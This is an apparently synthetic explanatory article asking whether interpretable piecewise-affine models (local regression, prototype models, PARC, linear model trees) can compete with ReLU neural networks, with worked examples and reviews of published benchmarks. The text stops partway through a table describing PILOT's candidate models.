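# Can interpretable piecewise-affine models compete with neural networks?

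## What a piecewise-affine model is, and when it counts as interpretable

A piecewise-affine model is a function that divides its input space into regions and applies one affine map in each. An affine map is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as in linear regression. Such models suit systems that behave almost linearly over a limited range but not overall, and a person can check each formula by hand. Many neural networks are also piecewise-affine, including ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks, whose units output max(0, z), but most people who work with ReLU networks regard them as black boxes. Whether interpretable models can compete with networks therefore depends on how a model chooses and stores its pieces, and whether a person can read them.

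### The general form

Let x stand for the list of inputs, and number the regions from 1 to K. The model is then

f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ whenever x lies in region k,

where Aₖ holds the weights for that region and bₖ is its constant. A region together with its affine map is an affine piece. The rule that finds the right k for a given x is the gate. Some gates blend several maps instead of choosing one.

*Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) also requires the regions to be finite in number, have flat boundaries, and cover the whole domain without overlapping except at their edges. If the number of regions didn't have to be finite, each point could be its own region and every continuous function would qualify, as *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) points out.

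Suppose a model predicts the heating power a house needs, in kilowatts, from the outdoor temperature x₁ (in degrees Celsius) and the wind speed x₂ (in metres per second).

| Region | Gate condition | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 16 | 1 |
| 2 | x₁ < 16 and x₂ < 5 | 9 − 0.5x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ < 16 and x₂ ≥ 5 | 8 − 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ |

On a day at 4 degrees with a wind of 10 metres per second, the temperature is below 16 and the wind is above 5, so region 3 applies and the prediction is 8 − 0.5·4 + 0.2·10 = 8 kilowatts. The formula also shows that, within region 3, each degree drop in temperature adds 0.5 kilowatts to the prediction and each extra metre per second of wind adds 0.2.

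Pieces 2 and 3 agree along their shared boundary, where both give 9 − 0.5x₁. The definition also allows jumps, such as the one between pieces 1 and 3. At 16 degrees and a wind of 10, the model predicts 1 kilowatt, but just below 16 degrees it predicts 2.

### Why a ReLU network is the same kind of object

In a ReLU network, each unit computes an affine function z of the previous layer's outputs and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise, and the list of which units are on for a given input is the activation pattern. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) writes a layer's pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The layer's output is D(Wh + b), where h is the layer's input, W its weights and b its constants. For a fixed D, this output is an affine function of h.

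Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units, z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4, and the output 2·max(0, z₁) − 3·max(0, z₂) + 1. At the input (3, 2) both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, so both units are on and each max(0, z) is simply z. Multiplying out gives

2(x₁ − x₂) − 3(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1 = −x₁ − 5x₂ + 13,

which is 0 at (3, 2), the same value that the network computes. The other patterns work the same way; a unit that is off drops out of the sum.

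| Units on | Region | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 4 | −x₁ − 5x₂ + 13 |
| first only | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 |
| second only | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 4 | −3x₁ − 3x₂ + 13 |
| neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 1 |

This table has the same form as the heating model's. A deeper network only adds factors to the matrix products. With two hidden layers, the weights for a given pattern are A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and the constant is W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃. Neighbouring patterns sometimes give the same affine map, so *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines a region as the largest connected set, with a non-empty interior, on which the network is affine.

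Every continuous piecewise-affine function can also be written as a ReLU network. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs. Researchers had earlier conjectured that the required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. One hidden layer is too few, because it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every feedforward ReLU network there is a regression tree, with a linear model in each leaf, that gives exactly the same outputs. If anything, the readable models can represent slightly more functions, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump. The trading firm Jane Street illustrates this limit on its blog with two pieces that don't meet at their boundary. A ReLU network could not compute the heating model for the same reason.

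Readable piecewise-affine models and neural networks therefore differ in how they parameterise their pieces and how many they have, not in the class of functions they represent. A readable model lists its pieces one by one, which Tao and colleagues note takes an excessive number of parameters when there are many regions. A network stores only its weights, from which the pieces can be worked out. In Jane Street's example, eight units acting on two inputs divide the plane into 37 regions. With a single output, that network stores 33 numbers, whereas the 37 affine maps alone take 111, not counting the region boundaries. The gap is larger for deeper networks. But because the pieces share weights, changing one weight alters every region in which its unit is on, and a person cannot look up the formula behind a prediction in the stored model.

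Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalize this difference in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They studied classifiers with yes/no inputs and asked how hard it is to answer questions about a decision, such as how many inputs, at minimum, must change to reverse it. For linear classifiers and decision trees, an algorithm can answer this in time polynomial in the size of the model. For ReLU networks the question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Trees and networks can both compute every function of yes/no inputs, so the difference lies in the representation. Part of the difference arises because running time is measured relative to model size. The tree that matches a network may be vastly larger than the network, and an algorithm that is fast relative to a huge tree may still be slow.

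### What makes the pieces readable

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives two tests that apply well to piecewise-affine models. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For a piecewise-affine model, passing both tests means having few regions, short formulas, a gate stated in meaningful inputs, and one piece per prediction. A model can look like a table of linear formulas and still fail any of these conditions.

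When a model has too many regions, each formula applies to almost no inputs. Cheng and colleagues warn that a trained network can produce activation patterns that are nearly unique to each input, which makes explanations very local and hard to compare. Many regions are less harmful when the gate is a tree, because a person can check a prediction by following a single path, though they still can't understand the model as a whole.

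Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a small model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who interprets the weight as the effect of vaccination will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

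The gate is easy to overlook, but a model with readable formulas is still hard to interpret if its gate is unreadable. When a training procedure fits the gate and formulas together, the prediction can come to depend mostly on the gate. Cheng and colleagues describe this for mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each input to one or a few simple local models. In an extreme case, the local formulas are nearly constant, so the prediction depends almost entirely on an unreadable router. A model is also hard to interpret when its inputs have no plain meaning. For images, the formulas in *REALM* apply to features computed by a convolutional network, so a large weight points to a learned feature that a person cannot readily name.

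Blending the maps breaks the last condition. Suppose the gate gives map k a share πₖ(x), and the model outputs the sum of πₖ(x)(Aₖx + bₖ) over all k. When an input changes, the shares change too, so a reader can no longer tell from the weights in Aₖ how the prediction responds. The model is also no longer strictly piecewise-affine unless the shares are constant within each region. Combining readable parts can also make a model harder to explain, as *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that several explanation questions have strictly higher computational complexity for an ensemble of trees or linear models than for a single one. A gate that puts nearly all the weight on one map avoids most of these problems.

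Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices using a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box, but everyone got the same prediction for each apartment. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely when they were good. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model on odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where it badly overestimated the price. That disadvantage essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd apartments, which suggests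 that the coefficients had distracted people. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task, so the result may not hold for an engineer who audits one model for weeks.

### The case for interpretable models, and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for preferring readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it, and recommends models that are interpretable by design, whose own structure is the explanation. She writes that an after-the-fact explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot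 tell which. An explanation may even reproduce the model's outputs while relying on different inputs.

This would matter less if opaque models were much more accurate, but Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. Such a list is a piecewise-affine model in which every formula is a constant. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, gives a reason to expect that such a model often exists. Many different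 models tend to fit a dataset about equally well, and a readable one may be among them.

The COMPAS example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. So although the comparison is a good argument against secrecy, it provides little evidence about model complexity.

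Her point about fidelity also needs adjusting for ReLU networks. Fixing the activation pattern gives an affine map that explains the network exactly throughout its region. The full set of these maps equals the original model, as her argument requires, but that set is long.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give the main philosophical reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that these explanations only approximate the model, but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations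 made joint performance worse. The reply successfully answers the claim that approximate explanations have no value. It does little to weaken Rudin's mandate, because comparing a black box with and without explanations does not show how an equally accurate readable model would have done.

The disagreement is then about how often such a model exists. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared several kinds of predictor on 13 real datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model (a sum of one curve per input) 0.900, and a plain linear model 0.883. A predictor rebuilt from the explanations of SHAP, a popular explanation method, reached 0.895. The explanations thus captured much of what the black boxes had learned, but an additive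 model fitted directly to the data did at least as well with no black box. The additive model still scored 0.017 below the black boxes, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to interactions between inputs. Piecewise-affine models could score higher than 0.900 because they can represent these interactions, which additive models cannot, by using the gate to make the effect of one input depend on another.

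Rudin's claim about accuracy was always strongest for tables of meaningful quantities. For language, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says that interpretability by design was long limited to simple models with too little expressive power, and surveys newer designs that aim to change this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a milder version of Rudin's view of explanations, saying that methods applied after training can succeed but standard training does nothing to guarantee it.

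### What it means to compete

A fair comparison covers memory and computing time as well as accuracy, which here means performance on data not used in training. Memory is the number of values a model must store, including those of its gate and of any network that prepares its inputs. Computing time includes both training and prediction, and a model can be slow at one but fast at the other. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

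Readability is the hardest property to score. Billa and colleagues approximate it with measures such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the size of a tree, and warn that there is no objective scale for comparing readability across different types of model. For piecewise-affine models, the natural measures are the number of regions, the number of non-zero weights per formula, the size of the gate, and the number of pieces used in one prediction. These work best for comparing similar models.

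The remaining measure is what one can prove about the model. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For the heating model, one might want to prove that the prediction never exceeds 17 kilowatts for temperatures between −10 and 30 degrees and winds of up to 20 metres per second. An affine map over a rectangle takes its largest value at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners of the three regions. The maximum is exactly 17 kilowatts, at −10 degrees and 20 metres per second.

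## Models built around stored points: local regression and prototypes

The gate of a piecewise-affine model can pick a formula for each input by measuring how close the input lies to stored points. A user can then justify a prediction by pointing to similar cases. The stored points may be the whole training set, as in local linear regression, or a few prototypes that each stand for many examples.

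### Local linear regression

Local linear regression fits a new affine map for each query x₀, the input that needs a prediction. It does this in four steps.

1. Give each training point xᵢ a weight wᵢ that shrinks with its distance from x₀. A common choice is wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x₀‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets the size of the neighbourhood.
2. Find the constant a and the slopes b that minimise the weighted squared error Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − a − b·(xᵢ − x₀))², where yᵢ is the recorded output for xᵢ.
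3. Predict a, which is the value of the fitted formula at x₀.
4. Discard the fit and start again for the next query.

Step 2 has an exact solution. If row i of the matrix X is (1, xᵢ − x₀), W is the diagonal matrix of weights and y is the list of outputs, then (a, b) = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy.

Suppose a house used 8.2, 7.0, 6.2 and 5.4 kilowatts of heating on four recorded calm days, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees. Each day's weight falls in a straight line from 1 at the query to 0 at a distance of 4 degrees. For a query at 4 degrees, the weights are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the fitted formula is 7.1 − 0.5(x − 4), so the prediction is 7.1 kilowatts. For a query at 5 degrees, the weights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the formula is 6.65 − 0.45(x − 5), so the prediction is 6.65 kilowatts, compared with 6.6 from the first formula.

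The formula also changes at every temperature in between. With smooth weights, local linear regression is therefore locally linear but not strictly piecewise-affine, because in general no region, however small, has a single affine map. The slopes still describe the data near the query, but they only approximate how the prediction changes as the query moves. Giving equal weight to the k nearest points and none to the rest would make the model strictly piecewise-affine, since the fit would stay the same until the set of neighbours changed. However, the prediction would jump between regions, and there would be a very large number of regions.

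Each prediction is easy to follow by Lipton's tests, because it comes from one short formula and a list of nearby cases. The model as a whole is not easy to follow, because the method computes each formula from its stored training data only when someone makes a query, so nobody can inspect the formulas in advance.

### Why distance works less well with many inputs

The method needs enough training points near the query, and these become harder to find as the number of inputs d grows, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with edges of length 1. A smaller cube that encloses a share r of the data needs an edge of r^(1/d). To enclose 1% of the data, the edge must be 0.10 in two dimensions and 0.63 in ten. A neighbourhood that wide is hardly local, and a straight line is unlikely to fit well across it. With the edge kept at 0.10,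 getting 100 training points into the neighbourhood would take 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in ten.

The standard convergence rate shows the same problem. If the true function has bounded second derivatives, its slope cannot change too abruptly, and a straight line fitted over a neighbourhood of width h misses the function by an amount proportional to h². This adds a term proportional to h⁴ to the squared error. The neighbourhood holds about nhᵈ of the n training points, so averaging over them reduces the squared error from noise to an amount proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). A wider neighbourhood raises the first error and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), which gives a mean squared error proportional to n^(−4/(d+4)).

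| Inputs | Edge of a cube holding 1% of the data | Factor by which the data must grow to cut squared error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 178 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 3,162 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1,000,000 |

The statistician Charles Stone proved in the early 1980s that no method, including neural networks, has a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness. A method can beat this rate only by exploiting further structure in the function or the data, so the comparison with networks depends on which structures each can use.

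Locally weighted projection regression (LWPR) uses one such structure. Sethu Vijayakumar and Stefan Schaal introduced it in 2000 for robots that learn while they move. A robot arm may have dozens of sensor readings, but around any one posture they tend to vary together in only a few directions. LWPR keeps a set of local models, each with a centre and a bell-shaped neighbourhood. Within each neighbourhood, it finds the direction in which the inputs vary most closely with the output, fits a one-dimensional regression along it, subtracts the result, and repeats on what remains. A few such directions replace a full regression on all inputs. LWPR adds a local model wherever no existing one is close enough, and it can discard each training example after using it. The final prediction is a weighted average of the local formulas, so LWPR shares the weaknesses of blending.

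The projections help only if the data locally vary in few directions. If the output curves in many independent directions, the number of local models LWPR needs again grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Prototypes and their cells

A prototype model stores far fewer points than the training set and sends each input to the nearest one. The inputs closest to a given prototype form its cell. Bemporad (2021), in *Piecewise linear regression and classification*, points out that these cells have flat boundaries. An input x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when ‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖². The term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

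2(q − p)·x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This condition is linear in x. For prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the boundary is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. A model that stores one affine map with each prototype is therefore strictly piecewise-affine, with as many regions as prototypes. Its gate can also be stated in one sentence: each input uses the formula stored with the most similar prototype.

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, is the classic way to train prototypes for classification. Each prototype carries a class label. For every training example, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype and moves it by a small fraction of the distance between them, towards the example if their labels match and away from it if they differ. With a fraction of 0.1, an example at (4, 3) moves a prototype at (2, 3) to (2.2, 3) if the labels match and to (1.8, 3) if they don't. Later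 versions update the nearest prototype with the right label and the nearest one with a wrong label at the same time, to minimise a stated error measure. The simple geometry also makes it possible to certify how far an input can move before its predicted class changes.

An LVQ model gives one constant answer in each cell, so it needs many prototypes to follow an output that varies steadily. With an affine map in each cell, a few prototypes could be enough.

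### PARC: fitting the cells and the formulas together

Fitting an affine map in each cell requires knowing which training points the cell contains, but choosing good cells requires knowing how well the maps fit. Bemporad's algorithm, PARC (piecewise affine regression and classification), alternates between fitting the maps and choosing the cells.

1. Sort the training inputs into K groups by distance, using the K-means clustering algorithm.
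2. Fit one affine map to each group by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
3. Fit the partition to the groups. The simpler option uses the average of each group as its prototype. The more flexible option gives each group an affine score and sends an input to the region with the highest score.
4. Move each training point (x, y) to the group j with the smallest value of (y − aⱼ·x − bⱼ)² + σVⱼ(x). The first term is the error of that group's formula, and Vⱼ(x) measures how poorly x fits into region j, for example by its squared distance from the prototype.
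5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no point changes group.

σ sets the trade-off between the two terms. At σ = 0, the algorithm assigns each point to the formula that predicts it best, even if the point lies in the middle of another group. The groups can then overlap so much that no gate could separate them using the inputs alone. At a very large σ, the outputs have no effect on the regions.

Bemporad proves that PARC always stops, because no step can increase the objective it minimizes and there are finitely many ways to group the points. It stops at a local minimum, so a different initial grouping can give a different model. Some points may end up outside their own group's region, so Bemporad suggests regrouping the points by region at the end and fitting the formulas once more. The model's output can jump at the boundaries between regions.

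Given 800 artificial samples of a function made of six affine pieces, the algorithm recovered the pieces quite well in 2.2 seconds. Bemporad also tested it on a smooth, wavy function of two inputs, measuring R², the share of the variation in the output that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On new data, R² was 0.548 for a single affine map, 0.883 for three pieces, 0.981 for five and 0.997 for twelve. Drawing the regions almost without regard to the outputs lowered R² to 0.816 with three pieces, but lowered it by only 0.005 with twelve. Placing the regions well therefore matters most when there are few of them, which is when a person can read the model.

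The next test used 26 regression datasets from a public collection, each with 500 to 5,000 examples. Bemporad chose the number of pieces by cross-validation and compared PARC with ridge regression, a decision tree with ten splits and a small ReLU network. The networks' published test scores equal their training scores on all 26 datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error, so only the comparisons with ridge regression and trees are usable. PARC beat ridge regression on 20 datasets and tied on two, and it beat the tree on 20.

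These totals overstate PARC's advantage because eighteen of the datasets are artificial, with outputs computed from the statistician Jerome Friedman's curved test functions. PARC beat ridge regression on all eighteen, in one case by 0.928 to 0.278. On the other eight datasets it won twice, tied twice and lost four times, never by more than 0.04. Extra pieces help a lot when the true function is strongly curved and the noise is low, but they barely helped on these eight.

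Too many pieces can also make predictions worse. On a dataset about air pollution with 400 training examples and 29 inputs, twelve pieces have 360 coefficients in total, nearly one per example. PARC scored 0.768 on the training data and −0.896 on new data, far worse than predicting the average. Ridge regression scored 0.095. This is the curse of dimensionality again, because each region needs enough points of its own to determine its formula.

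For classification, the comparison with neural networks is sound. On 21 datasets, Bemporad compared PARC with five regions, a ReLU network with five hidden units, and softmax regression, which is equivalent to PARC with one region. The network was more accurate than PARC on twelve datasets, less accurate on four, and tied with it on five. Average accuracy was 66.2% for softmax regression, 68.5% for PARC and 71.0% for the network. Most of the network's lead came from five simulated genetics datasets in which the class depends on combinations of genes. On the other sixteen, the average gap was about one percentage point. PARC had the best training accuracy on about three quarters of the datasets, so it lost its advantage because it overfit, not because it lacked flexibility.

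A network with five hidden units is very small, and Bemporad acknowledges that deep networks or random forests may score better. He chose small networks because he wanted a model that other software can optimise over, for example to search for the input that brings the output closest to a target. An exact search of this kind took 8 milliseconds on a PARC model with three regions and 1.4 seconds on one with thirty.

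### Overlapping neighbourhoods with a chosen centre

PARC places its own prototypes, whereas *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) lets the user choose points of interest, such as an insurer's typical clients. Each point has a radius and an affine map that applies to every input within that radius. One more affine map covers all other inputs. Training finds the radii and the maps, and it can also find the points if the user specifies only how many there should be.

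The balls may overlap. During training, an example that lies in two balls counts against both maps if both predict it badly, which pushes overlapping maps to agree. If they still disagree on a new input, Diaby and colleagues propose reporting the ambiguity and leaving the choice to the user. The balls have curved boundaries, so the model doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires flat ones, but its gate is still easy to state.

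The method comes with a risk bound, a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the training data. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Let P be a distribution fixed before training and Q the one that training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data differs from the loss on m training points by at most

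(1/λ)[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)] + λs²/(2m).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P, the user tunes λ, and s limits how widely the loss can vary. Training minimises the training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/λ, the parts of the bound that depend on Q.

For a classification task with two balls, the full guarantee is too loose to be of much practical use, although Diaby and colleagues call the result tight. The training loss was 0.292 and rose to 0.324 with the KL term, but these figures leave out the other two terms. The experiments set λ to at least the number of training points, so the last term is at least s²/2. With two balls the loss can reach 2, and the standard value of s for a loss between 0 and 2 is 1, so this term adds at least 0.5. The guarantee also covers a model drawn at random from Q, whereas the tests used a single model built from Q's averages.

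The accuracy tests compared the method with support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM separates two classes with one flat boundary. A Gaussian SVM separates them with a curved boundary and classifies a new point by its similarity to many stored training points. Most people regard it as opaque. On two artificial classification tasks with known points of interest, the method was right 78.2% and 96.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% and 93.8% for the Gaussian SVM. The linear SVM's accuracy was close to chance. These tasks suited the method because Diaby and colleagues had built the data from round regions that each needed a different line. The method's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when the algorithm had to find the points of interest itself.

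On eight classification datasets, they compared the mixture only with League of Experts, a method that puts linear models in regions that don't overlap. With each method at its best setting, the mixture scored about 10 and 16 percentage points higher on two datasets, and the two methods were within two points of each other on the other six. The larger gap was on Ringnorm, an artificial benchmark in which one class forms a compact cluster inside the wider cloud of the other, so a ball is close to the ideal region.

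Eight real regression datasets are a fairer test of what the balls add. The table shows R² on new data for the method with no balls, the best result with one to four balls, and the regression versions of the two SVMs.

| Dataset | No balls | Best with 1–4 balls | Linear SVM | Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Baseball | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Concrete | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
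| Daily electricity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Laser | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Stock prices | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Treasury | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weather in Izmir | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Local maps helped on four datasets and made no difference on the other four. The largest gaps to the Gaussian SVM in the table are 0.14 on the laser data and 0.10 on the stock data, though Diaby and colleagues describe these results as not far from the SVM's. Picking the number of balls by test score also favours the mixture. On the stock data, the mixture scored 0.75 with two or four balls but 0.52 with three, probably because training can get stuck in poor local minima, even though the algorithm restarts ten times per ball to reduce this risk. The experiments did not include a neural network.

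### Control policies built from recorded states

Researchers have compared prototype models with neural networks more directly in control. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The program learns a policy, a rule that turns the robot's current state into an action. Their policy stores K prototype states, each with an action, and acts according to how similar the current state is to each prototype.

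Each stored action is a constant, not an affine function of the state. Prototype i gets the weight wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²), where s is the current state, sᵢ is the prototype, cᵢ is a learned importance and τ is fixed. The average action is then

(w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1).

The extra 1 stands for a default action of zero. With two prototypes and weights of 3 and 1, the policy outputs 0.6 times the first action plus 0.2 times the second. Far from every prototype, the weights vanish and the policy returns the default action, so a user can also see that the state is unfamiliar. Because the weights vary smoothly, the policy is neither piecewise-constant nor piecewise-affine. Akrour and colleagues considered using only the nearest prototype, which would have made the policy piecewise-constant, but found that version hard to train.

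Every prototype must be a state that the robot has actually visited, so training alternates between two kinds of update. Gradient ascent adjusts the actions and importances, and random search replaces prototypes with recorded states. The search favours sets in which each state lies close to only one prototype. A neural network estimates the value of states during training, but the finished policy does not include it.

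Akrour and colleagues tested their policy on seven tasks, with 25 runs of each. They compared it with neural networks that had two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained with one of two standard algorithms, PPO or TRPO. They report the rewards only in plots, but they count the wins. With the most prototypes (20 on the three easier tasks and 40 on the four walking and running tasks), their policy beat the PPO network on five tasks and the TRPO network on two. With the fewest (5 and 10, respectively), it lost to both networks on all seven. It did clearly better than linear policies overall, and five prototypes were enough to beat them on the easier tasks.

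Results varied a lot between robots. On a four-legged robot with 28 state variables, a policy with ten prototypes (378 parameters) was enough to walk, and one with 40 (1,488 parameters) clearly outperformed both networks. The network had 6,544 parameters. On a two-legged walker, even a policy with 40 prototypes only learned to keep the robot upright.

The small policies are readable, unlike a neural network. For a one-legged hopping robot, three of the ten prototypes produce nearly all of the movement: one for pushing off, one for turning the ankle in the air and one for landing. Akrour and colleagues reached this description by watching animations of each prototype's action, and they did not test whether other people could do the same. Training with only three or four prototypes from the start failed to produce a walking robot, so getting such a simple description requires training a larger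 policy and then pruning it.

They also measured how much reward is lost by requiring the prototypes to be real states. When gradient methods could place the prototypes freely, with an added constraint that kept the robot exploring, at least one of PPO and TRPO outperformed their method on each of the four walking and running tasks. But the resulting prototypes included impossible postures, such as a robot whose limbs passed through its body, and nobody could relate them to the movement. Requiring real states therefore sacrificed some reward but made the prototypes meaningful.

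All of these models need a distance measure that reflects real similarity. Akrour and colleagues used Euclidean distance between states and warn that it may not suit more complex inputs such as images. Two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, so prototype models for images usually measure distance between features that a deep network has computed.

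## Trees with an affine model in each leaf

A decision tree chooses a region by comparing one input at a time with a threshold, for example by testing whether the temperature is below 16 degrees. Each answer leads down one branch until the path reaches a leaf. Because no test combines two inputs, the tree doesn't need a distance measure that weighs a degree against a metre per second. An ordinary regression tree has a constant in each leaf, while a linear model tree has an affine map, which makes it a piecewise-affine model whose regions are boxes.

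### Why constant leaves approximate slopes badly

Suppose the heating power a house needs falls linearly from 9 kilowatts at 0 degrees to 1 kilowatt at 16 degrees. The best single constant leaf predicts 5 kilowatts, with an error of up to 4. A split at 8 degrees gives two leaves that predict 7 and 3, and the largest error drops to 2. Four equal leaves reduce it to 1 kilowatt, and sixteen reduce it to 0.25. One affine leaf with the formula 9 − 0.5x₁, where x₁ is the temperature, has no error and stores two numbers.

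The curse of dimensionality makes this worse. If the output has a slope in each of d inputs, halving the error takes about 2ᵈ times as many constant leaves. The tree also misrepresents the slope, because a small change in temperature doesn't change the prediction unless it crosses a threshold, where the prediction jumps.

Affine leaves also help with smooth curves. Halving the width of a leaf roughly halves the largest error of a constant but quarters that of an affine map. Künzel, Saarinen and colleagues point out in *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) that trees with affine leaves can therefore be much shallower without losing accuracy. However, an affine leaf can give absurd predictions for inputs outside the range of the training data.

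### From the first model trees to M5

Trees with an affine model in each leaf are older than CART (classification and regression trees), the standard algorithm for constant leaves, which dates from 1984. Künzel and colleagues trace them to a 1976 method by Leo Breiman and William Meisel that split the data along randomly oriented planes and fitted a linear model on each side. In 1979, Friedman proposed a method that fits a line in one input on either side of a threshold at each node, then passes the residuals (the remaining errors) to the two branches. The prediction is the sum of the fits along the path to the leaf.

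Ross Quinlan introduced M5 in 1992, and it became the most popular linear model tree. M5 first grows a tree as if each leaf would hold a constant. It then fits a linear regression in each leaf, prunes the tree and smooths the predictions.

M5's weakness is that it chooses splits as if each leaf will predict a constant, then fits an affine model in each leaf. Suppose a building's energy use is lowest at 18 degrees and rises equally fast towards 8 and 28 degrees, and the data cover this range evenly. Splitting at 18 degrees and fitting a line on each side would be exact. But average energy use is the same on both sides of 18, so that split does not improve a constant prediction. The best split for constants is near 12 or 24 degrees, so the bend at 18 falls inside one of the two leaves.

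The remedy is to judge each possible split by the error of the affine maps it would produce. Fitting two new regressions for every threshold would be slow, so Künzel and colleagues sort the examples by the input being split and move them one at a time from the right side to the left. A regression depends on the data only through sums over the examples, and moving one example changes each sum by one term. With d inputs, each update takes time proportional to d², regardless of the number of examples.

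Wang, McTavish and colleagues (2026) used similar updates in *CLARITree* and compared their method directly with M5. They limited all trees to at most four splits on any path. Their greedy tree, which takes the leaf models into account when choosing splits, had a higher R² than M5 on 15 of 16 datasets. On California house prices, it scored 0.73 and M5 scored 0.60. The split rule may not explain the whole difference, because they also tuned the penalty on large weights in their own trees' leaves.

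### How PILOT builds a tree

PILOT (piecewise linear organic tree) revives Friedman's approach and adds safeguards against overfitting. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, designed it to be about as fast as CART. At each node it considers five models for each input:

| Model | What it fits to one input | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom v |
|---|---|---|---|
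| CON | a constant | 1 | 1 |
| LIN | a straight line | 2 | 2 |
| PCON | a different constant on each side of a threshold | 2 | 5 |
| BLIN | two lines that meet at the threshold | 3 | 5 |
| PLIN | two lines that need not meet | 4 | 7 |

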